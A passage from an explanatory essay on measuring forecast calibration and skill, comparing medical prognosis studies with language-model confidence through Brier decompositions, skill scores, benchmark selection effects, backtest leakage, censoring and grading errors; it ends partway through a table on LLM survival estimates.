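Resolution and AUROC both measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but only AUROC depends on the direction of the separation. If a model states 10% on every right answer and 90% on every wrong one, its resolution is as high as possible and its AUROC is 0. Anyone who knew to reverse the figures could use them to tell which answers were right. Resolution doesn't reflect the model's error, but reliability does.

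*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* uses Murphy's method to compare stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and a signal from inside the model. The signals' overall ECEs were too close to tell apart, but they came from different sets of questions (in a follow-up analysis, 1,166 for stated confidence and 2,451 for agreement). The paper therefore also compares the signals on 842 questions for which all three were available.

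| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Signal from inside the model | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The ECEs are further apart on these questions. Stated confidence has half the ECE of agreement, but agreement has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. Recalibrated stated confidence mostly stays near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, so it resembles Model A.

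The researchers recalibrated the signals separately for each combination of model and task, so some of the resolution comes from differences in difficulty between tasks rather than from information in the signals about particular questions. This applies to all three signals, so it doesn't obviously explain why agreement did better. Agreement also took about ten times as much computation, because it needed ten answers to each question. The study tested only small models.

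### Bias, slope and scatter

Yates also presents a second decomposition, which needs no groups. It starts by comparing average confidence on right answers with average confidence on wrong ones. His formula has five terms, which simplify to:

Brier score = p × (1 − p) × (1 − slope)² + bias² + scatter

- Bias is average confidence minus overall accuracy.
- Slope is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for Model A. It is not the calibration slope.
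- Scatter is the variance of confidence among answers with the same result, averaged over the right and wrong answers. It measures variation that has nothing to do with whether the answer was right.

Model B's average confidence is 90.4% on right answers and 79.0% on wrong ones, so its slope is 0.114. Its bias is 0.17 and its scatter is 0.007. The three parts of the formula are 0.165, 0.029 and 0.007, which add up to its Brier score. After recalibration, the bias is 0 and the slope rises to 0.286. The scatter also rises, to 0.043, because the two confidence figures are now further apart, so more scatter does not always mean worse forecasts.

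*The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (Arkes et al., 1995) applied this method to prognoses from physicians, their patients, and the patients' surrogate decision-makers. The physicians had the best overall scores but did not always do better on bias or scatter. Their estimates were too pessimistic, another exception to doctors' reputation for overoptimism. The patients had low scatter because they put most of their estimates in the most optimistic category. A language model that nearly always states 95% would have low scatter for the same reason.

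Yates called the relationship between forecasts and outcomes, which slope measures, "the heart of forecasting skill". He thought researchers emphasised calibration, perhaps at the expense of more important qualities. The PiPS2 results support this concern. The doctors' mean estimate of 30-day survival was 2.1 percentage points too low. The square of this bias is 0.0004, so removing the bias would barely have changed their Brier score of 0.169.

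### Skill and the null model

A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the event happens. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who estimate the probability that patients have a disease. The first has a Brier score of 0.13, and 10% of the patients in that group have the disease. The second has a score of 0.23, and 45% of the patients have it. Giving every patient the group's overall frequency would score 0.09 on the first group and about 0.25 on the second. The first diagnostician therefore did worse than this simple rule and the second did slightly better, even though the first has the better (lower) Brier score.

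The forecaster who follows this rule is the null model, and its Brier score is p × (1 − p), the same as Murphy's uncertainty. Skill measures improvement over it:

Skill = 1 − (Brier score / null model's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and the null model has a skill of 0. The first diagnostician's skill is −0.44 and the second's is 0.07. Model A's skill is 0, and Model B's is 0.05 before recalibration and 0.29 after. On the 842 matched questions in the comparison of confidence signals, skill was about 0.15 for stated confidence and 0.28 for agreement.

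Overconfidence can easily make skill negative. In the kidney injury study, the model's confidence was almost constant at about 86%, while its accuracy was 49%. If every stated confidence had been exactly 86%, the model's Brier score would have been about 0.39, against 0.25 for the null model, and its skill would have been about −0.55. The null model has an unfair advantage, since it uses the overall frequency in the test sample, which a real forecaster can't know in advance.

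Medical researchers call skill the index of prediction accuracy (IPA). Stone and colleagues (2022) report surprisingly high IPAs for the PiPS2 clinicians. For the doctors' 30-day estimates, they give a Brier score of 0.169 and an IPA of 0.720. Their null model is the usual one, which gives every patient the overall probability of survival. Since 60.3% of patients survived 30 days, its Brier score would be 0.603 × 0.397, or 0.239. The IPA should then be 1 − 0.169 / 0.239, or about 0.29.

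The published value matches a different calculation, 1 − 0.169 / 0.603, which divides by the survival rate itself. The published values for doctors and nurses at all six dates match this calculation to within about 0.002. Dividing by the survival rate compares the clinicians with a forecaster who is certain that every patient will die by the date in question. That forecaster's Brier score at 30 days is 0.603, because it is completely wrong about the 60.3% who survive.

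The recalculated skill values in this table are new, not published results. They use the rounded figures in the paper.

| Days | Patients alive | Null model's Brier score | Doctors' Brier score | Doctors' published IPA | Doctors' recalculated skill | Nurses' recalculated skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.984 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.056 | 0.036 | 0.962 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
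| 7 | 86.3% | 0.118 | 0.070 | 0.921 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 75.0% | 0.188 | 0.129 | 0.828 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 60.3% | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.720 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 43.2% | 0.245 | 0.183 | 0.578 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Two of the paper's conclusions still hold. Both professions did better than the null model at every date, and doctors did better than nurses. The gap between the professions at 30 days is larger than the paper reported. The values are 0.29 and 0.20, while the published ones were 0.720 and 0.681.

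The conclusion that accuracy improves as death approaches is weaker. The doctors' published IPA falls steadily from 0.984 at one day to 0.578 at 60 days, but their recalculated skill is highest at seven days and falls only to 0.25 at 60 days. Their one-day Brier score of 0.016 is low largely because nearly every patient survived the first day. The null model, which doesn't distinguish between patients, scores 0.024. Rounding alone could also change the one-day skill by about 0.03 in either direction.

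The journal's page for the paper by Stone, Chu and colleagues shows no correction. PLOS ONE's *Correction* (2021) concerns the earlier PiPS2 paper on prognostic tools, which the journal republished because the original included the wrong file. It does not address the IPA values. Stone, Chu and colleagues said they would place their data in University College London's repository, so other researchers should be able to check the recalculation against the individual estimates.

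## Which cases are tested: reference classes and case mix

When a doctor gives a patient a 60% chance of being alive in 30 days, we need to know which group of patients the 60% refers to. In PiPS2, 60.3% of the patients lived that long, but all of them had incurable cancer and most were in palliative care units. The share would probably be lower among patients over 85 and higher among those who can still walk to a clinic. An 87-year-old who walks to the clinic belongs to both groups, and there may be too few such patients on record to estimate their survival rate.

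A probability's reference class is the group of cases in which it should match the observed frequency. The reference class problem is that every case belongs to many groups, which have different frequencies. This is also true of questions put to a language model. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. It belongs to at least three groups, and a model might be right on 80% of questions about birds, 65% of questions with a number for an answer and 15% of questions that other models have failed.

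Choosing the narrowest group doesn't solve the problem, because narrow groups contain few cases. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) give the example of an insurer who wants to estimate whether a customer will die within a year but has no records of people identical to her in every way. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects probabilities understood as degrees of belief as well as those understood as frequencies. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *Using Group Data for Individual Patients*, note that evidence-based medicine has traditionally used everyone in a clinical trial as the reference class for each patient. Reporting a single calibration error for a whole benchmark similarly treats all its questions as one reference class.

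### How prognosis studies fix the class

Researchers can state which group a prognosis study's results describe by reporting who was eligible, where and when, even though they can't find the one correct class for a patient. Gerlach, Weber and Schmidtmann (2025), in *The 'Surprise' Question in Haemato-Oncology*, asked doctors at a German university hospital's outpatient clinic about every cancer patient on the daily appointment lists from October to December 2012. Of 864 patients, 148 turned out not to have cancer, doctors failed to rate 36, and the researchers lost track of eight, which left 672. The researchers also checked the lists against the doctors' answers every day, so they would have noticed if doctors were skipping the difficult cases.

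The 672 patients were at many different stages of illness. An inception cohort avoids this by enrolling everyone at a common early point, such as the day of diagnosis. A study that enrols whoever attends a clinic misses people who died soon after diagnosis, so it contains too many long survivors.

Hospice studies have the opposite problem, because they enrol people already judged to be dying. The review by Glare and colleagues included only patients whom researchers considered terminal or whom doctors had referred to a hospice. The faults they found in its eight studies included a narrow range of patients and the lack of an inception cohort.

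Late enrolment can make a calibrated doctor look overoptimistic. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a 60% chance of living two months, and 60 of them do. Of the 40 who die sooner, 30 get worse quickly and enter a hospice. Of the 60 survivors, 20 get worse quickly and enter one. A researcher who studies the hospice patients finds that 20 out of 50 lived two months, which is 40% instead of the predicted 60%. This effect should be smaller if the researcher asks for a new estimate at admission, as Christakis and Lamont did in Chicago, because the doctor can then account for the decline. Selection may still explain part of the Chicago result if the referring doctors didn't know how quickly their patients were getting worse.

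Patients are also harder to rank when they are more alike. In Glare and colleagues' data, doctors' estimates explained 51% of the variation in survival overall, but less within groups of patients with similar general functioning: 46% for the sickest patients, 35% for the middle group and 24% for the healthiest. Part of the doctors' overall success came from telling very sick patients from less sick ones. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, therefore advise researchers to interpret measures of discrimination in light of case mix, which is the make-up of a test sample, especially its difficulty and how often the event occurs.

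### Grouping by prediction or by outcome

Researchers can also create a selection effect after collecting the data, by grouping cases according to outcome. Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients an 80% chance of survival and another 100 a 20% chance.

| Predicted chance of survival | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |

The doctor is perfectly calibrated. But the average predicted chance of survival was 32% for the 100 patients who died, which looks too optimistic, and 68% for the 100 who survived, which looks too pessimistic. Any forecaster who is less than certain will show this pattern, so a test of calibration has to group cases by prediction.

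In one analysis, Gerlach and colleagues compare patients by outcome and report that doctors judged life expectancy realistically much more often for those who survived the year. The doctors' answers matched the outcome for 528 of the 567 survivors (93%) and 42 of the 105 patients who died (40%). However, the doctors expected 88% of all patients to survive. Someone who predicted survival for a random 88% of the patients would, on average, be correct for 88% of those who lived and 12% of those who died. Much of the contrast therefore comes from how rarely the doctors predicted death.

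Glare and colleagues group patients by predicted survival in their main graph. If predictions of six months or less had been correct medians, about half of the patients would have outlived them, but no more than a quarter did. The grouping therefore did not cause the overoptimism in those studies, although late enrolment may have contributed to it.

The same care is necessary with language models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families consistently gave high confidence to wrong answers. This alone doesn't show that they were overconfident. A model that states 95% confidence on 1,000 answers and gets 950 right is calibrated, even though it gave 95% confidence to all 50 wrong answers.

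### Benchmarks made from earlier models' failures

Some benchmarks select questions by outcome before anyone tests a new model. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected questions that leading models could answer. Phan and colleagues logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. The final benchmark has 2,500 questions.

OpenAI used a milder filter to build SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one of the four answers was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*).

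A filter like this can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. An earlier model missed 45 of the questions this model got right and 60 of the 100 it got wrong. If a benchmark developer keeps only the 105 questions the earlier model missed, the newer model still states 90% on each but gets only 45 of them (43%) right.

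| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| Earlier model wrong | 105 | 45 | 43% | 90% |
| Earlier model right | 895 | 855 | 96% | 90% |

On the filtered benchmark, the model appears overconfident by 47 percentage points because the two models tend to fail on the same questions. If the earlier model's 105 errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have missed about one in ten questions of each kind, and the new model's accuracy on the filtered questions would still be about 90%.

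Wei and colleagues tested models from Anthropic to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, though Claude declined to answer 35% and GPT-4o only 1%. The questions were therefore hard for both companies' models. The OpenAI models that were asked to state their confidence consistently overstated it.

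At the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, eight models answered between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is "partially by design", and the question filtering that lowered accuracy must also account for some of the calibration error. They also interpret the high calibration errors as a sign of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time.

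Keeping only the questions that a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proposed questions have wrong keys, and the filtering model answers 90% of the other 980 correctly. The filter keeps 98 sound questions and nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 2% to about 17%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, reports that flawed questions biased the accuracy and calibration figures measured on the original.

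Lowering confidence on every question can also be mistaken for progress. If the model in the example stated 50% on everything instead of 90%, its gap on the filtered questions would fall from 47 points to 7, but its gap on all 1,000 would rise from 0 to 40. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) discusses this effect in models that estimate whether a piece of code will work. Prompting them to look for problems lowered their estimates. In some cases they lowered their estimates uniformly, which improves calibration whenever success is rare, and in others they lowered them more for code that failed.

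Defenders of filtered benchmarks can reasonably reply that people do ask hard questions, and that a good forecaster should notice when a question is hard. The model in the example states 90% confidence both on questions it gets right 43% of the time and on questions it gets right 96% of the time. If it had stated 43% and 96%, the filter would have revealed no overconfidence. The benchmark has therefore exposed a real weakness, even though the model isn't overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues found a similar weakness in real models, whose confidence varied too little with difficulty.

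This reply has limits. If a question looks ordinary but contains a trap, even an excellent forecaster may not know that an earlier model failed on it. A filtered benchmark also can't show whether "90%" is accurate for the questions that people usually ask. Developers could test confidence on both the filtered set and the full set by keeping the questions that the filter rejects. In the example, they could grade a random 100 of the 895 rejected questions and count each one 8.95 times. If the model gets 96 of them right, its estimated accuracy on all 1,000 questions is (45 + 8.95 × 96) / 1,000, or about 90%.

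Calibration can also vary between benchmarks simply because accuracy does. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were well calibrated on two older exam benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but poorly calibrated on SimpleQA and other harder benchmarks. A model that always states 95% confidence would produce this pattern if its accuracy were close to 95% on the older benchmarks and much lower on the harder ones.

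### What the Surprise Question shows about case mix

Clinicians often ask themselves the Surprise Question, "Would you be surprised if this patient died within a year?" If the answer is no, the patient may need palliative care. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, combined 56 groups of patients, totaling 68,829 people. The pooled sensitivity was 0.69, meaning clinicians had answered "not surprised" for 69% of the patients who died. The positive predictive value, the share of "not surprised" patients who died, was only 0.40.

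The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common death is. Suppose clinicians answer "not surprised" for 69% of patients who will die and 31% of those who will live. If 100 out of 1,000 patients die, clinicians give this answer for 69 of those who die and 279 survivors, so the predictive value is 20%. If 300 die, they give it for 207 of those who die and 217 survivors, and the predictive value is 49%. Gupta and colleagues found a similar difference in practice, with a predictive value of 22% in studies where fewer than 14% of patients died and 58% in those where more than 23% died.

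Gerlach and colleagues' study shows the same effect within one clinic.

| | Blood cancers | Solid tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 512 | 160 |
| Died within a year | 53 (10%) | 52 (33%) |
| Doctor "not surprised" | 31 | 50 |
| Died, out of those "not surprised" | 12 (39%) | 30 (60%) |

Doctors' "not surprised" answers were at least as informative for blood cancers as for solid tumours, although doctors missed more of the deaths from blood cancers. They answered "not surprised" for only 12 of the 53 patients with blood cancers who died, compared with 30 of the 52 with solid tumours. The answer raised the odds of death from 53:459 to 12:19 for blood cancers, a factor of 5.5, and from 52:108 to 30:20 for solid tumours, a factor of 3.1. Its predictive value was lower for blood cancers because a smaller share of those patients died. With only 31 and 50 "not surprised" answers, the difference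 between the two factors could be due to chance.

These factors are likelihood ratios. Davis (2024), in a letter titled *The Surprise Question*, argues that researchers should report them because predictive values depend heavily on how common death is. But likelihood ratios can also change with case mix. Gupta and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about 2.4 in the studies with the fewest deaths and 1.9 in those with the most.

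Verbal labels for models' confidence have the same weakness as "not surprised". Answers labelled "fairly confident" could be 39% accurate in one subject and 60% accurate in another, even if the model spots errors equally well in both. A stated percentage should account for this difference, and researchers can check whether answers given "60%" confidence are correct 60% of the time in each subject.

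### Designing a test for language models

In medicine, internal validation tests a prediction model on patients from the same source as the data used to build it, while external validation uses patients from a different but related setting. Binuya and colleagues describe three kinds of external validation, and each has an equivalent for testing a language model's stated confidence.

| External validation | In medicine | For a language model |
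|---|---|---|
| Temporal | More recent patients | Questions from a later month |
| Geographic | Patients in another place | Questions from another country or website |
| Domain | A different kind of care | A different subject or kind of user |

Some clinical prognosis researchers call temporal validation a weak test, because only the date has changed, and domain validation the strongest test. AI researchers who fit a correction to a model's stated confidence on a random half of a benchmark and test it on the other half are doing only internal validation.

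A design for testing stated confidence could borrow these ideas. The following steps are a proposal.

1. State the population of questions, including who asked them, where and when, and how many the researchers excluded for each reason.
2. Take a random sample. If it includes extra hard questions, record how many and weight the results accordingly.
3. Report calibration by subject and difficulty. Measure difficulty without using the tested model's own errors, for example with ratings from experts.
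4. Fit any correction on all subjects except one, test it on that subject, and repeat for each subject.
5. Compare the model with a separate null model for each subject.

No sample suits every purpose. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for judging medical prediction studies. Its users assess whether the exclusions left a representative set of participants and, separately, whether the participants match the intended use. Humanity's Last Exam might suit a company that sells a research assistant to scientists, but not one that runs a homework helper. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that ConfidenceBench's 200 English multiple-choice questions may not represent other languages or longer conversations.

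Reporting by subject can reveal errors that an overall figure hides. Michael and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident on logical reasoning questions from a law school admission test, but underconfident on science questions and the English section of a college admission test. The rule of thumb of at least 100 right and 100 wrong answers applies separately to each subject for which researchers want to estimate a slope.

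For the fourth step, suppose a model states 90% confidence on equal numbers of history, law and chemistry questions, and answers 85%, 80% and 60% of them correctly. A correction fitted on all three subjects changes "90%" to 75%, which matches the overall accuracy. Leaving out one subject at a time gives a more realistic test of the correction.

| Subject left out | "90%" becomes | Share right in that subject |
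|---|---|---|
| History | 70% | 85% |
| Law | 72.5% | 80% |
| Chemistry | 82.5% | 60% |

The corrected figures are wrong by 7.5 to 22.5 points. A company that applies the correction to a new subject, such as medicine, should expect errors of about this size.

A null model for each subject prevents a forecaster from getting credit for knowing only which subjects are hard. Suppose someone gave every patient with a blood cancer in the German clinic a 10% risk of death and every patient with a solid tumour a 33% risk. Compared with a single null model (16% for everyone), this forecaster has a skill of about 0.07. The skill drops to zero when each group has its own null model, because the forecaster gives the same risk to all patients with the same kind of cancer.

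Even a single null model can be hard to beat. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested language models on 300 prediction-market questions against a null model that always forecast 40%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than the null model, with a skill of 0.057. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting had a skill of −0.799.

### Calibration in many overlapping groups

The groups in these examples don't overlap, but real questions can belong to several at once. A chemistry question may also be in Spanish and have a numerical answer. Correcting the model's stated confidence on chemistry questions may then worsen its calibration on Spanish ones.

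Multicalibration is a method for handling this. Roth and Tolbert define it using a list of groups and a tolerance. A set of predictions is multicalibrated if, in every group on the list, the average prediction is within the tolerance of the observed frequency. A group can also depend on the prediction itself, such as "chemistry questions marked 90%". The basic procedure is simple:

1. Find a group where the average prediction is off by more than the tolerance.
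2. Shift all the predictions in that group by the size of the error.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The procedure always ends because each shift improves the Brier score by the group's share of all questions times the square of the error. If chemistry makes up 10% of the questions and confidence there is 20 points too high, the shift lowers the Brier score by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. Since a Brier score must be between 0 and 1, there can be at most 250 shifts of that size.

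Multicalibration needs a lot of data. The amount grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the tolerance shrinks or the rarest group gets rarer. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points can take about 400 graded answers in each group. If a group makes up 1% of questions, a random sample needs about 40,000 questions to include 400 from that group, far more than SimpleQA or Humanity's Last Exam contains. Researchers can reduce that total by sampling rare groups more heavily.

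Two multicalibrated forecasters can still disagree about the same case. Roth and Tolbert describe a way to reduce such disagreements. Researchers form one group of cases where the first forecaster's probability is clearly higher than the second's, and another where it is clearly lower. In each group, at least one forecaster must be wrong on average, and comparing both with the observed frequency shows which. Correcting the error and repeating the process brings the forecasters closer together. In Roth and Tolbert's example, both forecasters start with Brier scores of 0.1 or better, and getting them to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases takes on the order of 800 rounds and 34,000 cases.

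The procedure can't settle a disagreement about a single patient or question. If one forecaster gives the hummingbird question 60% and the other gives it 90%, both figures may be consistent with the results in every group large enough to check.

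## Follow-up: when predictions are recorded and how outcomes are found

After choosing the cases, researchers have to make many decisions about how to collect the predictions and find out what happened. Hoesseini, Offerman and colleagues (2020), in *Physicians’ clinical prediction of survival in head and neck cancer patients*, studied patients with incurable cancer at a hospital in Rotterdam. They measured survival from the consultation at which a doctor told the patient that the cancer was incurable. Of 318 eligible patients, 269 had a survival estimate from their doctor. The researchers excluded 50 whose doctors had given the estimate more than three weeks after the consultation, 27 who died by euthanasia and one who was still alive at the end of the study. They then compared the remaining 191 patients with the 127 others, and median survival was 12 weeks in both groups.

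Of the 191 estimates, 59% were too long, 23% were too short and 18% were correct, meaning within 25% or two weeks of actual survival. The correlation between estimated and actual survival was only 0.04, so these estimates, unlike those in most studies, barely separated patients who lived longer from those who died sooner. The median estimate was 20 weeks whether patients died earlier than estimated, about when estimated or later. Doctors were right about only 8 of the 66 patients who lived for six weeks or less, from which Hoesseini and colleagues conclude that doctors were less accurate close to death. However, such a result is almost inevitable when doctors give most patients a similar estimate and researchers then group the patients by outcome.

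The steps of follow-up apply to language models as well.

| Step | Prognosis study | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record the prediction before anyone can know the outcome | The doctor gives an estimate at the first visit | The model gives a probability before the event, or without access to later information |
| Fix the starting time | Survival counts from the same point for every patient | Every model forecasts from the same date |
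| Find every outcome | Researchers look up every patient in a death registry | Researchers grade every answer and wait for open questions to resolve |
| Judge outcomes without seeing the prediction | Whoever decides whether a tumour has grown doesn't know the estimate | Researchers remove the stated confidence before grading |
| Report losses | Researchers count missing estimates and patients they lost track of | Researchers count refusals, ungradable answers and open questions |

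PROBAST+AI, the checklist by Moons and colleagues, covers most of these steps. For example, it includes questions about whether the information behind a prediction was available when the prediction was supposed to be made, and whether the people who judged the outcomes did so without knowing that information.

### Forecasts of events that have already happened

A model's high confidence on a factual question, such as when the Eiffel Tower opened, is justified if the answer appeared many times in its training data. But timing matters when a model forecasts events. The safest test uses questions about the future, but the answers can take months or years to arrive, so researchers often use a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date.

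*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak into a backtest. Many forecasting systems search the web, and date limits on search engines are unreliable. A Google search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned results about US presidential elections, although the date became strongly linked to US politics only in January 2021. A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff. One version of GPT-4o normally denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, which was after its official cutoff. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date. They note that this could have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed the visit in October.

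A common check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check can indicate a leak where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better, relative to human forecasters, on the older half of the questions. A model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later, which produces the same pattern as a leak.

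Even a partial leak of the outcome can improve a score substantially. Suppose that, without the leak, a model would give 60% to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 80% and the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.04. More generally, if the forecast moves a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w).

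Zhang and Stadie prove that one can't tell from forecasts and outcomes alone how much of a score comes from leaks. They propose measuring it either by testing for a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, or by comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events. They found one sign of leakage among frontier models, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged. Their methods could still have missed small leaks.

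### Questions that are still open

Some outcomes are still unknown when follow-up ends, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within a year. After six months, 20 have happened and the other 80 are unresolved. If a researcher scores only the resolved questions, every answer is "yes" and 40% looks far too low, because a question can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only at the deadline. In the same way, leaving out patients who are still alive makes survival look shorter than it is and doctors look more optimistic than they are.

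Waiting for the full year solves the problem if all the questions started together. If they didn't, some may still be open when the study ends. Suppose the researcher has followed 40 of the 80 open questions for only six months. The other 40 started earlier and have been followed for a full year, and for 10 of them the event happened in the second six months. Three ways of estimating how many events happen within a year then give different answers.

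| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Count only questions with a final answer | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Treat every open question as a "no" | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Kaplan–Meier | 1 − (80 / 100) × (30 / 40) | 40% |

The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine, uses each case for as long as someone observed it. In the first six months, 80 of 100 questions passed without the event. In the next six, 30 of the 40 that the researcher was still following did. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.75 gives a 60% chance that the event doesn't happen within a year, so the forecaster's 40% was right. In practice, the calculation has a separate step for each time t at which an event occurs:

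S(t) = Πᵢ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here S(t) is the estimated share of cases without the event by time t, dᵢ is the number of events at step i, and nᵢ is the number of cases under observation just before it. The method assumes cases with short follow-up would have turned out like the others. This assumption fails if, for example, the sickest patients stop coming to the clinic, or if a forecasting website cancels questions when the event starts to look unlikely.

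Including only questions that have already been resolved can also give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a researcher who runs a backtest in 2025 can include this question only because she has died. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore infer that the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had a similar flaw. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if researchers could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers, which amounts to following every question to its deadline.

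### Errors in the recorded outcomes

Answer keys and automated graders are more error-prone than death registries, which can miss someone who moved abroad. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that searched the web to resolve forecasting questions.

Even random grading errors distort calibration. Suppose a grader wrongly reverses 5% of all results, and a perfectly calibrated model states 95% confidence on some answers and 60% on others. The recorded accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, for the first group and 59% for the second. The model looks overconfident, mostly at the top of the scale, and its calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.74. A benchmark with this grader also rewards a model for understating its confidence. If the model is right 99% of the time on some questions, it gets the best expected Brier score by stating 94%.

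Checking the recorded errors by hand is an efficient remedy. If the model states 95% on 1,000 answers and 950 are right, this grader records about 95 errors, and half of them are correct answers marked wrong. Rechecking those 95 answers would remove nearly all of the distortion. Neither the person rechecking them nor the automated grader should have access to the model's stated confidence. If a grader marks responses that sound certain more leniently, it will count some confident errors as correct and hide the model's overconfidence.

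### Live forecasting benchmarks

Live benchmarks avoid most leaks by using questions about events that haven't happened yet. They are also closer to prognosis than trivia tests are, because the model estimates the probability of an event. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of its questions come from prediction websites, and the rest come automatically from databases of prices, armed conflicts and other statistics. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a new system because it found that a reliable estimate takes about that many days of predictions (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025).

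The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the differences between superforecasters and several leading systems were small enough to be due to chance. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, combines web searches with forecasts from several models. On questions from prediction websites, this system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute had earlier extrapolated that parity would come in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027 (*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*).

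The human forecasts date from 2024, so the humans and the newest systems answered different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a human record that stopped two years ago. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

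A contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point difference could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. Both benchmarks therefore support the conclusion that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters.

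These scores measure whole systems, including their searches, and may be a poor measure of a model's own judgement. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can match the crowd by copying the current odds from a prediction website. They suggest giving every system the odds and measuring how much it improves on them.

### Language models as survival estimators

Researchers have also asked language models to estimate patients' survival, as doctors do. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, a study led by Microsoft Research, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on patients with lung, breast, colorectal, pancreatic or prostate cancer. Of these patients, 5,010 came from a public dataset called MSK-CHORD and 18,208 from the private records of Providence, a US hospital network. The researchers turned each patient's data into a short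 description and asked the model for the chance that the patient would be alive at six-month intervals up to ten years.

They compared the model with random survival forests, a statistical method that averages many decision trees. They trained a separate forest for each cancer in each dataset, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had no special training. The table shows the average error in predicted survival for the five groups for which the paper's text gives figures.

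| Group | Patients who died during follow-up | GPT-5.6 Sol's error (years) | Forest's error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, MSK-CHORD | 51% | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Prostate, MSK-CHORD | 35% | 5.52 | 6.58 |
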